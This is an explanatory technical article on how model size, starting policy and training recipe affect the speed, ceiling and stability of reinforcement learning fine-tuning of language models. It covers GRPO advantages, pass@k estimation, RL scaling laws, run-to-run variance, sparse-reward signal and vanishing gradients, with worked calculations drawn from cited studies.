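# How model size affects the stability and final performance of reinforcement learning fine-tuning

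## Reinforcement learning fine-tuning and how its outcome is measured

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a later stage, the model generates answers to problems, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The method suits tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and programming, and the gains can be large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, the average score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over a single training run.

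The gains also depend on the model's size, measured by its number of parameters (numerical weights). Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from one family, Qwen2.5, and found that the larger ones started with better performance and generally improved faster. Larger models usually finish with better performance too, and practitioners often say they train more stably.

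There are three competing explanations for why larger models do better in reinforcement learning fine-tuning. The first is size itself, because a network with fewer parameters can represent less, so it learns more slowly and stops improving at a lower level. The second is the starting policy, which is the model just before reinforcement learning begins. On this view, pretraining leaves larger models with more good answers to reinforce, and a small model with an equally good start should do about as well. The third is that the recipe (the algorithm, its settings, the numerical precision, the order of the data and the length of the run) suits small models poorly, and that they would close much of the gap under one that suited them.

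### One training step

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. Tan and colleagues, like many others, trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced.

Each training step begins by sampling a group of complete answers, called rollouts, from the current policy for every prompt in a batch. The DeepSeek-R1 run used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, or 512 per step, while DeepSeekMath used 64 per question. A program then checks each rollout and returns a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It checks mathematics problems by comparing the final answer with a reference, and programming problems by running the code against tests. The quality of the reasoning that led to the answer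 does not affect the reward.

A raw reward is a poor guide to how hard to push. A correct answer to a problem that the policy nearly always solves carries little news, whereas a correct answer to one that it usually fails is worth reinforcing strongly. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, deals with this by training a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group as the yardstick:

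advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The squared deviation is 0.5625 for each correct rollout and 0.0625 for each wrong one. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so the update reinforces a rarer success more strongly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update, even if every answer is wrong, because every deviation is zero.

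The algorithm then multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction of weight change that would make that rollout more likely. To complete the training step, it averages these products and moves the weights a small distance in the resulting direction. Every token (word fragment) in a rollout has the same advantage, so if a wrong solution contains nine sound steps and one mistake, the update penalizes all ten.

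Two methods limit abrupt changes to the policy. Clipping uses the ratio of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Once this ratio has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not improve the training objective. The two policies diverge as the model trains on a set of rollouts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed fifteen times by the last batch. Many recipes also penalize the policy for diverging from a frozen reference copy of the model. The whole cycle then repeats, and DeepSeek's training ran for 10,400 steps.

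### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The two scores can differ widely. Chen, Tworek and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that Codex, an early code-writing model, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

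To estimate pass@k for a problem, they drew n samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With the eight rollouts above and k = 4, there are 70 ways to pick four, and 15 of them miss both correct rollouts, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. A simpler method raises the observed failure rate to the fourth power, which gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, and its estimates are too low on average.

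Fine-tuning can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions, because pass@k at large k depends mostly on problems that the model almost never solves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose, but its pass@1024 fell from 27 of the 30 questions to 25. The base model (the pretrained model they started from) had solved one of the two lost questions three times in 1,024 tries and the other once, while the trained model never solved either. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model trained on BoxNet, a planning task, pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3% while pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. The AIME drop could easily be chance (p = 0.5 in their own test), and a model that never solves a question in 1,024 tries may still have a success rate of nearly 0.3% on it.

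### Learning speed, ceiling and run-to-run variance

"Learns better" can mean at least three things. Learning speed is improvement per unit of training data or compute. The ceiling is the performance that a training curve approaches as compute grows. Run-to-run variance is the spread of results across repeats of the same training with different random seeds. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it may improve quickly but stop improving early, or have a high average score but widely varying results between runs.

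Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separate speed from ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to each run:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount of compute C, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that R(C) approaches as C grows and the denominator shrinks toward 1. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, since the denominator is then 2. B sets how steep the rise is. Going from a quarter of the gain to three quarters takes nine times the compute when B = 1 and three times when B = 2.

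An invented pair of runs shows why the distinction matters. Both start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have B = 2.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Fast run (A = 0.55, Cmid = 2,000) | Slow run (A = 0.65, Cmid = 6,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.425 | 0.335 |
| 6,000 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 18,000 | 0.547 | 0.615 |

The curves cross at about 8,700 GPU-hours, so someone who stopped both runs at 6,000 would prefer the one with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues designed the method to prevent this mistake.

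The learning speed at any moment depends on B, the total gain A − R0, and how far along the curve the run is, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Cmid marks the halfway point and gives little information about where the plateau begins. A is an extrapolation, and a short run may not determine it precisely. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls the room for improvement, A − R0, plasticity. This differs from A, because a strong starting policy can have a high A but little room to improve.

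Tan and colleagues define test loss as the failure rate, 1 minus the pass rate, and fit a different formula, log(loss) = −k · log(compute) + E, separately for each model size. The slope k measures learning speed, since doubling the compute multiplies the failure rate by 2 to the power −k. The formula lets the failure rate fall to zero, so it has no pass-rate ceiling to compare across model sizes.

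The quantity k also measures speed in proportional terms, which matters when models start at different levels of performance. If the same increase in compute cuts one model's failure rate from 80% to 72% and another's from 40% to 36%, both have the same k, although the first gained eight percentage points and the second four. Whether the larger of two models "learns faster" can therefore depend on the choice between proportional improvement and percentage points. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) makes the broader point that a benchmark gain alone does not show its cause, which may be a higher ceiling, a quicker approach to the same ceiling, or a change in how the experimenters measured performance.

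### What "variance" refers to

Claims that small models train less stably run together several kinds of noise.

Noise in the gradient estimate arises within a single run. If the policy's true success rate on a prompt is 25%, a group of eight rollouts will contain exactly two correct answers only about 31% of the time, one about 27% of the time, and none about 10% of the time. The advantage of a correct rollout therefore varies from group to group, and so does the update. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this variance as a key driver of training efficiency and criticizes GRPO for dividing by a standard deviation whose estimate from a small group is noisy. In simulations in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the error of the gradient estimate fell as the group grew, and with eight rollouts it was already close to that of an idealized version of the algorithm.

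With a fixed number of rollouts per step, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, so *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing the group size that minimizes the error under a fixed budget. In severe cases, a large error can lead to collapse, where performance falls sharply and does not recover. Without collapse, group size may have only a slight effect on the outcome. When Khatri and colleagues varied it from 8 to 32 with the total batch fixed, the fitted curves barely changed.

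Evaluation scores would be noisy even if training were perfectly repeatable. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this noise into prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from which questions the benchmark happens to include. Averaging over many samples reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, and a naive comparison of two such models needs a difference of 11 points to reach the conventional 5% significance level. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. By the same arithmetic, the standard error on a 30-question AIME is about 9 points for a single pass through the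 test, so a modest difference there between a small model and a large one is weak evidence by itself.

Run-to-run variance is the variation between repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, which controls such things as the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that this variation was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. The claim about stability and size needs evidence from repeated runs, and some exists. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and of about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion, with three seeds at each size.

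Such figures include evaluation noise. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, but two of them were evaluated only once, which is not enough to tell how much of a difference comes from training. Similar scores across seeds, however, do not show that the result would hold up on new questions, because runs tested on the same questions share the same data noise, as Wang notes.

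### What "capacity" refers to

The word "capacity" is just as ambiguous. Strictly, it means what a network of a given size can represent, and total parameter count is the usual proxy. DeepSeekMath uses the word this way when it conjectures that a 1.3-billion-parameter model "lacks the capacity" to absorb code and mathematics together in pretraining.

The number of parameters that training can change may be much smaller than the model's total. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 LoRA addition has 131,072 trainable parameters, less than 1% as many. A very large model trained with LoRA can therefore have fewer trainable parameters than a small model trained in full, though it also uses its fixed weights. If the large model still performs better, the cause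 cannot be that the small model had too few trainable parameters.

"Capacity" can also mean what the starting policy can already do. Measures of this include its pass@1 and pass@k before reinforcement learning, where pass@k also picks up answers that the model finds only occasionally. Capacity in this sense can vary a great deal at a fixed size. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), ten runs with 20-million-parameter models had fitted ceilings from 0.12 to 0.47, with higher ceilings for the better-pretrained models.

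In ordinary comparisons, models with more total parameters also start from better policies. Tan and colleagues used a single architecture so that parameter count would be the only variable. But their larger models also began with higher pass rates, so the comparison alone cannot separate the effect of size from that of a better start.

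## The view that model size sets the speed and the ceiling of learning

If size itself limits learning, a larger model should gain more from the same reinforcement learning and level off at a higher score. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned 63 models to measure how performance depends on model size, compute and data.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

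Tan and colleagues trained base and "instruct" versions of Qwen2.5 in seven sizes. Alibaba, the developer, had already tuned the instruct versions to follow instructions. Every model was trained using GRPO and a verifiable reward on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, in order of increasing difficulty. Tan and colleagues ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 held-out problems from the same source.

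The table gives the final scores. Its last two columns apply the scaling law explained below to the base models.

| Parameters (billions) | Final pass@1, base | Final pass@1, instruct | Slope k | Cut in failure rate from 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.014 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.216 | 0.025 | 6% |
| 7 | 0.338 | 0.380 | 0.047 | 10% |
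| 14 | 0.450 | 0.488 | 0.070 | 15% |
| 32 | 0.540 | 0.590 | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 | 0.607 | 0.617 | 0.114 | 23% |

The law extends the earlier formula for the failure rate L to any number of parameters N, with either compute or data as the training resource X:

log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

E(N) sets the overall level for a given size, and the slope k(N) depends on size as follows:

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

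Kmax is the slope that an extremely large model would approach, and N0 is the size at which a model has half that slope. For base models, a fit to the early part of training gives Kmax = 0.135 and N0 = 13.1 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model then has k = 0.135 / (1 + 13.1/7) = 0.047. Ten times the compute multiplies its failure rate by 10^−0.047, or 0.90, a cut of about 10%. By the same calculation, ten times the compute cuts the failure rate by 1% for the smallest model and 23% for the largest.

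Under the law, halving the failure rate takes about 430 times as much compute at 72 billion parameters, 2.5 million times as much at 7 billion, and more than 10^60 times as much at 0.5 billion, where the slope is so shallow that performance has a ceiling in practice.

Larger models also did better for a given amount of data. This comparison is more favorable to them because it ignores the extra compute they need for each step. For a model of fixed size, ten times the data takes ten times the compute, so the slope is the same on both axes and only E(N) changes.

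Two checks support the law beyond the original fit. Tan and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The constants from the smaller base models give a slope of 0.122 at that size, reasonably close to the 0.114 in the table. They also repeated the experiment on four Llama 3 instruct models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same formula fitted with R² above 0.99. The improvement carried over to other mathematics benchmarks but hardly at all to code or science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

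### Flattening beyond 32 billion parameters

The slope k keeps rising with model size, but each doubling adds less. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds 0.023 to k, while going from 72 to 144 billion would add only 0.010. Tan and colleagues put the start of this flattening at about 32 billion parameters. The final scores of the instruct models also flatten, rising only 2.7 points between 32 and 72 billion parameters, though this difference is uncertain because the standard error on 500 questions is about 2.2 points.

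With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because each of its training steps takes less compute and it completes more of them. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, describe the same trade-off among Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a larger policy gets fewer rollouts and updates, and they found that the best choice depended on the combination of model size and how the compute was divided. They trained with LoRA and few random seeds, so their results are weak evidence for the exact crossover points.

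It is hard to say where the flattening begins, because the study includes only one model size above 32 billion parameters and the formula has a limit built in. Estimates of N0 for Qwen2.5 range from 11.5 to 28.3 billion parameters, depending on the model version and the fitting method.

In an appendix, Tan and colleagues offer a second formula that separates what size limits from what training can improve:

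L(N, D) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α + λ(N) / (1 + (D/D0(N))^β)

Here D is the amount of training data, and L∞ is the failure rate that would remain however large the model. The second term is a size-limited loss, which shrinks as the model grows but not with more reinforcement learning. Its N0 is a different constant from the one above. λ(N) is the part of the failure rate that training can remove, and D0(N) is the amount of data needed to remove half of it.

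This is the clearest mathematical form of the size view, since each model size has its own ceiling. The fitted values of λ are 0.07 at 3 billion parameters, 0.19 at 7 billion, 0.25 at 14 billion, 0.33 at 32 billion and 0.31 at 72 billion. Larger models therefore had much more to gain from training, up to about 32 billion parameters.

The values of D0 are more surprising because they show no consistent trend with model size. They range from about 3,600 to 5,900 samples, and the 72-billion-parameter model has the highest. Under this formula, larger models improve more per sample because their total improvement is larger, but they don't complete a given fraction of it in fewer samples.

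The appendix is weaker evidence for a ceiling than it might seem. Tan and colleagues took the size-limited term from pretraining research, so the formula assumes such a limit and does not test for one. They estimated λ from only the first 30% of each run. They also say λ depends on how a model was pretrained and how well that pretraining matches the task, so it does not measure size alone.

### Other comparisons between large and small models

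Khatri and colleagues compared two models at much larger budgets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Scout has 16 subnetworks, called experts, but sends each token through only some of them, using 17 billion parameters per token. It passed the smaller model's performance with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

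The fitted curves suggest that Scout's advantage lies mainly in its higher ceiling, which was 0.710. The 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling was 0.610 in the standard setup and 0.645 with a larger batch. Both gaps exceed the error margin of about 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues estimated from repeated runs. Scout approached its ceiling no faster than the smaller model did in the standard setup. It needed 4,242 GPU-hours to make half its gain, compared with 2,542 for the smaller model, and its curve was less steep, but its higher ceiling still let it overtake the smaller model. With the larger batch, the smaller model needed 10,909 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

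This comparison cannot isolate the effect of size, however, because it covers only two models, and Scout also differs from the 8-billion-parameter model in architecture and pretraining. Changes to the training recipe moved the smaller model's ceiling by a similar amount, in one case from 0.52 to 0.61.

The same experiments show that a power law can predict the wrong ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to roughly the first half of the 100,000-hour run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Tan and colleagues' law may therefore describe the rising part of each curve very well without reliably predicting where the curve levels off.

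Results from several smaller studies are consistent with those of the two large ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions with the same outside grader, and the larger ones earned higher scores from a separate reference panel. The larger models may have scored higher partly because they started out better. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each trained model with its base model. The trained model's answers won 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion.

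That result has a different weakness, which is that the larger models may have learned from better feedback. The method uses comparisons between answers to train a model to generate better ones. It relies on judging being easier than generating, and the experimenters expected this gap to widen with size. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives much the same explanation for its results, in which the gains in pass@k were largest at 4 and 8 billion parameters and results at 0.6 and 1.7 billion were mixed. Both studies show that size can help, but partly by improving the quality of the reward.

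*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) trained convolutional networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The best network size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, so with a hundred times the compute, the best network was seven to eight times larger. This is good evidence that size can limit reinforcement learning even without pretraining. It does not support making a network as large as possible, because every compute budget had a best size, and in one stretch of the Craftax results that size fell as compute rose. It is unclear how far the finding extends to language models, which begin with a great deal of knowledge.

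### The argument from bug fixing

Practitioners sometimes argue more bluntly that certain tasks are beyond a small model's reach. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, argues that repository-level bug fixing was beyond a 14-billion-parameter model. The roughly 280 tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software.

In the first run, the model received a reward only if its fix passed the tests. The run collapsed within about 30 steps, and the model's answers shrank to around four tokens. Verma tried five more versions, adding limits on how the policy could change and partial rewards for intermediate steps. The last version stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn. Its mean reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The partial rewards gave the algorithm something to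 reinforce, but they favored activity such as running commands and producing edits over repairing the bug.

The argument from these results has three steps:

1. Fixing a bug of this kind requires a model to keep a large body of code in view, find the fault, work out a repair and make consistent edits across several files. One failure anywhere in the chain spoils the result.
2. A model's size limits how reliably it can complete such a chain, and 14 billion parameters is too few for most of these bugs.
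3. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it already does occasionally. If it almost never succeeds, there is nothing to build on.

The third step does not depend on size, because a model of any size would stall if its starting policy almost never earned the reward. The second step needs evidence, and a single failed series of runs cannot provide it. Verma limits the conclusion to this test setup, its sparse reward and its 280 tasks, and recommends a denser training signal rather than a bigger model.

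Other results support that caution. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 14-billion-parameter model fixed 43.1% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and its 8-billion-parameter model fixed 37.2%. The final stage of reinforcement learning, focused on code repair, added 3.5 points to the larger model's score and 5.6 to the smaller one's.

Wang and colleagues' approach differed from Verma's in ways that made success much more common. They started with supervised fine-tuning and separated locating the fault from repairing it, so the model did not have to complete the whole process in one attempt. Their reward measured how closely a repair resembled the human one, so a near miss earned partial credit. They also removed problems on which the much larger DeepSeek-R1 earned no credit in eight attempts. Models with 14 billion parameters, or even 8 billion, can evidently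 fix some repository-level bugs.

Model size still affects scores when the method stays the same. The survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) lists scores of 44.4% and 57.6% for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the SWE-Lego system, and 10.6%, 16.4% and 20.6% for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of SWE-Gym.

Differences between methods can be larger than these. A second survey, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), includes a 7-billion-parameter system at 42.4% and a 72-billion-parameter one at 32.8%. The systems in these surveys use different training methods and software tools, and not all of them rely on reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence of what small models can do than of how they learn.

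### Problems with attributing the scaling law to size

Tan and colleagues' law remains the best support for the size view, but part of the pattern comes from the choice of scale. Because k is a proportional measure, the same drop in failure rate counts for more in a model that already fails less often. A drop from 0.45 to 0.40, for example, counts for more than twice as much as one from 0.95 to 0.90.

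The appendix formula shows how strong this effect can be. If F is the failure rate that remains after unlimited training, the slope halfway through the improvement is

k = (β/2) / (1 + 2F/λ)

Suppose two models have the same β and a λ of 0.2, and gain the same number of points from the same data, but one has a floor of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The first has a slope of β/16 and the second β/8, so the second appears to learn twice as efficiently.

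The choice of measurement scale exaggerates the effect of model size on learning speed, but larger models still gain more in percentage points. The slopes in the table and the final scores give a rough estimate of the gain from the last tenfold increase in compute: 1.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.6 at 7 billion, 11.4 at 32 billion and 11.8 at 72 billion. In percentage points, the 72-billion-parameter model's advantage over the 7-billion-parameter one falls from 2.4 times to 1.6 times, and its advantage over the 32-billion-parameter one almost disappears.

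Pretraining is a more serious problem because it ties model size to the quality of the starting policy. If every Qwen2.5 model was pretrained on the same amount of text, the largest received 144 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, because the compute needed per token grows with the number of parameters.

Model size is less closely tied to learning speed and final performance across families, where models of similar size differ widely. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters peaked at about 50% on the held-out problems, close to the 48.8% of the Qwen2.5 instruct model with 14 billion, a fifth of the size. The Llama model's fitted slope is about 0.077, slightly below the 0.083 of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model. The same formula fits both families, but the number of parameters alone does not determine how fast a model learns or how well it performs at the end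 of training.

Tan and colleagues also tested the released models of Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, on the same problems without training them further. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 17.8%, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model after reinforcement learning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 28.8%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 11.6% after reinforcement learning. A final score of 7% or 12% is therefore not the limit for models of roughly those sizes.

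These are finished reasoning models, so the gap reflects everything Alibaba did differently. More pretraining may explain part of the gap. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) puts the pretraining of Qwen3 8B at about 36 trillion tokens, against 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1 8B, so models of the same size can differ widely in pretraining. Unexpectedly, the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 41.8%, higher than those with 8, 14 and 32 billion. One possible reason is that Tan and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, which would lower the scores of models that reason at length. The scores of the larger Qwen3 models may therefore understate their ability.

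Every model in the study trained with the same settings, including a learning rate of 1e-6 (one millionth), which controls how far the weights move at each step. This is a fair test of size only if the settings suit every size equally well, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached higher accuracy on grade-school mathematics with a learning rate above 1e-6, although its progress was less steady. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) found that GRPO was sensitive to the learning rate at 1.7 billion parameters, and that smaller batches with more updates worked better for the same amount of data. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) chose the rate separately for each model, from a range in which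 1e-6 was the lowest option.

The shared learning rate is probably reasonable for the middle of the size range. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and also settled on 1e-6 for batches of 1,024 rollouts. They found that the rate should rise with the square root of the batch size. In the game-playing experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that the best rate barely changed as compute grew, which suggests that using a single rate does not necessarily distort a scaling study. Neither result shows that 1e-6 is right for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and only a separate search at each size could confirm it.

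The training problems may also have favored the larger models. Tan and colleagues ordered the problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them, so "easy" meant easy for a 7-billion-parameter model. The shallow slope at 0.5 billion parameters may be partly due to this ordering, which was based on a model fourteen times larger.

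## How a low starting success rate slows learning and makes it erratic

The smallest model in Tan and colleagues' study finished training with a score of 7%, so the great majority of its rollouts received no reward. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt, so a model that rarely succeeds has little to learn from.

### The share of useful groups

Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability p, and the G rollouts in a group are independent. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases every advantage is zero, so the share of groups that contribute to the update is

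useful share = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetric, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time gets as few useful groups as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

The table assumes that every prompt has the same p. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026) points out that when prompts differ, the useful share is the average of the formula over all of them. Because the formula is concave in p, any spread among the prompts lowers this share for a given average success rate. If every prompt has p = 0.1, then 57% of groups of eight are useful. If a fifth of the prompts have p = 0.5 and the model never solves the rest, the average is still 0.1, but only 20% of groups are useful. The model in the second case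 may still learn well, since its useful groups contain many successes and the skills it learns may carry over to other prompts. The average success rate is a rough guide to how much signal a model receives.

In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed all 50 attempts on 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter version failed all 50 on 25.8%. The larger model therefore has slightly more to learn from, although a model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of a few percent on that problem. Zhang and colleagues have since added a notice to the preprint saying that they are investigating an issue that may change the results.

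### Signal and noise with two possible answers

Even the useful groups give a noisy estimate of the gradient. In the simplest case, the policy gives either a right answer, with probability p, or a wrong one, with probability 1 − p. Its only parameter is z, the log-odds of the right answer.

The gradient of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. With p as the baseline, the advantages are also 1 − p and −p. Each sample therefore contributes (1 − p)² if it is right and p² if it is wrong. Over many samples,

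mean = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

variance = p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ − p²(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

signal-to-noise ratio = mean / standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) / |1 − 2p|

When p is small, the ratio is roughly √p. Averaging n samples multiplies it by √n, so the signal matches the noise at about n = 1/p. The exact figures are 7 samples at p = 0.1, 97 at p = 0.01 and 997 at p = 0.001. (At p = 0.5 the noise disappears altogether, but only because this policy has a single adjustable number.)

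GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not help much when successes are rare. In a group of eight with one success, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it makes both the update and its noise about three times as large.

*LearnAlign* (2025) derives the same mean, p(1 − p), and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same factor when the advantages are normalized. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general bound for real networks. Their signal-to-noise ratio is a squared quantity, and for N rollouts it is below 4N·p(1 − p) whenever p is under 1/4 or over 3/4. The square of the two-answer result satisfies this bound.

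*Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that advantages control the size of the update. The paper computed the true gradient for individual rollouts in models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and found that the gradient's size correlated almost perfectly with the size of the advantage.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes training at a low success rate p as long stretches without any signal, followed by "an outsized jump". This is a fair description because, although the noise shrinks as p falls, the signal shrinks faster.

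### Waiting for the first success

If the policy stays fixed, the number of rollouts up to and including the first success has a geometric distribution, with

mean = 1/p

standard deviation = √(1 − p) / p

At a success rate of p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 rollouts on average, with a standard deviation of 999.5. One run in ten gets its first success within about 105 rollouts, and another one in ten needs more than 2,300.

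If a prompt gets eight rollouts per pass through the data, a wait of 1,000 rollouts takes 125 passes, which may be impractical. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from repeating training data up to 25 times, but saw clear overfitting at 100.

Training on many prompts at once reduces the effect of this luck. If all 512 rollouts in a batch have p = 0.001, about 40% of steps include at least one success. Luck matters more when the model has to discover one thing, such as a strategy or an answer format, that lets it solve many prompts. An early success raises p, so the next one comes sooner, and runs with different seeds diverge. This is one possible reason some seeds fail when training starts from an early pretraining checkpoint.

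### Vanishing gradients

Giving a weak model more rollouts reduces the noise, but it leaves the mean gradient as small as before.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards for that prompt barely vary:

size of expected gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of reward)^(2/3)

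L is the length of the output, and γ measures how strongly the weights affect the model's outputs. The formula does not include the average reward, so a model that always earns the same mediocre reward also fails to improve. When the reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so it is small when success is rare.

The policy with two answers shows what this does to training time. Each step moves z in proportion to p(1 − p), and a small change in z changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p). The success rate therefore grows as

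dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Supervised fine-tuning on the right answer moves z in proportion to 1 − p instead, which gives dp/dt = p(1 − p)². Solving both equations gives the time to reach a 50% success rate, in the same arbitrary units and with no sampling noise:

| Starting p | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

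Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for linear models. Reinforcement learning time grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the reward variance (about 1/p here), while supervised training time grows only logarithmically.

They then looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using two small early language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low, nearly constant rewards. On one of these, NarrativeQA, the variation in a prompt's reward before training correlated at 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the prompt's average reward. For supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.05.

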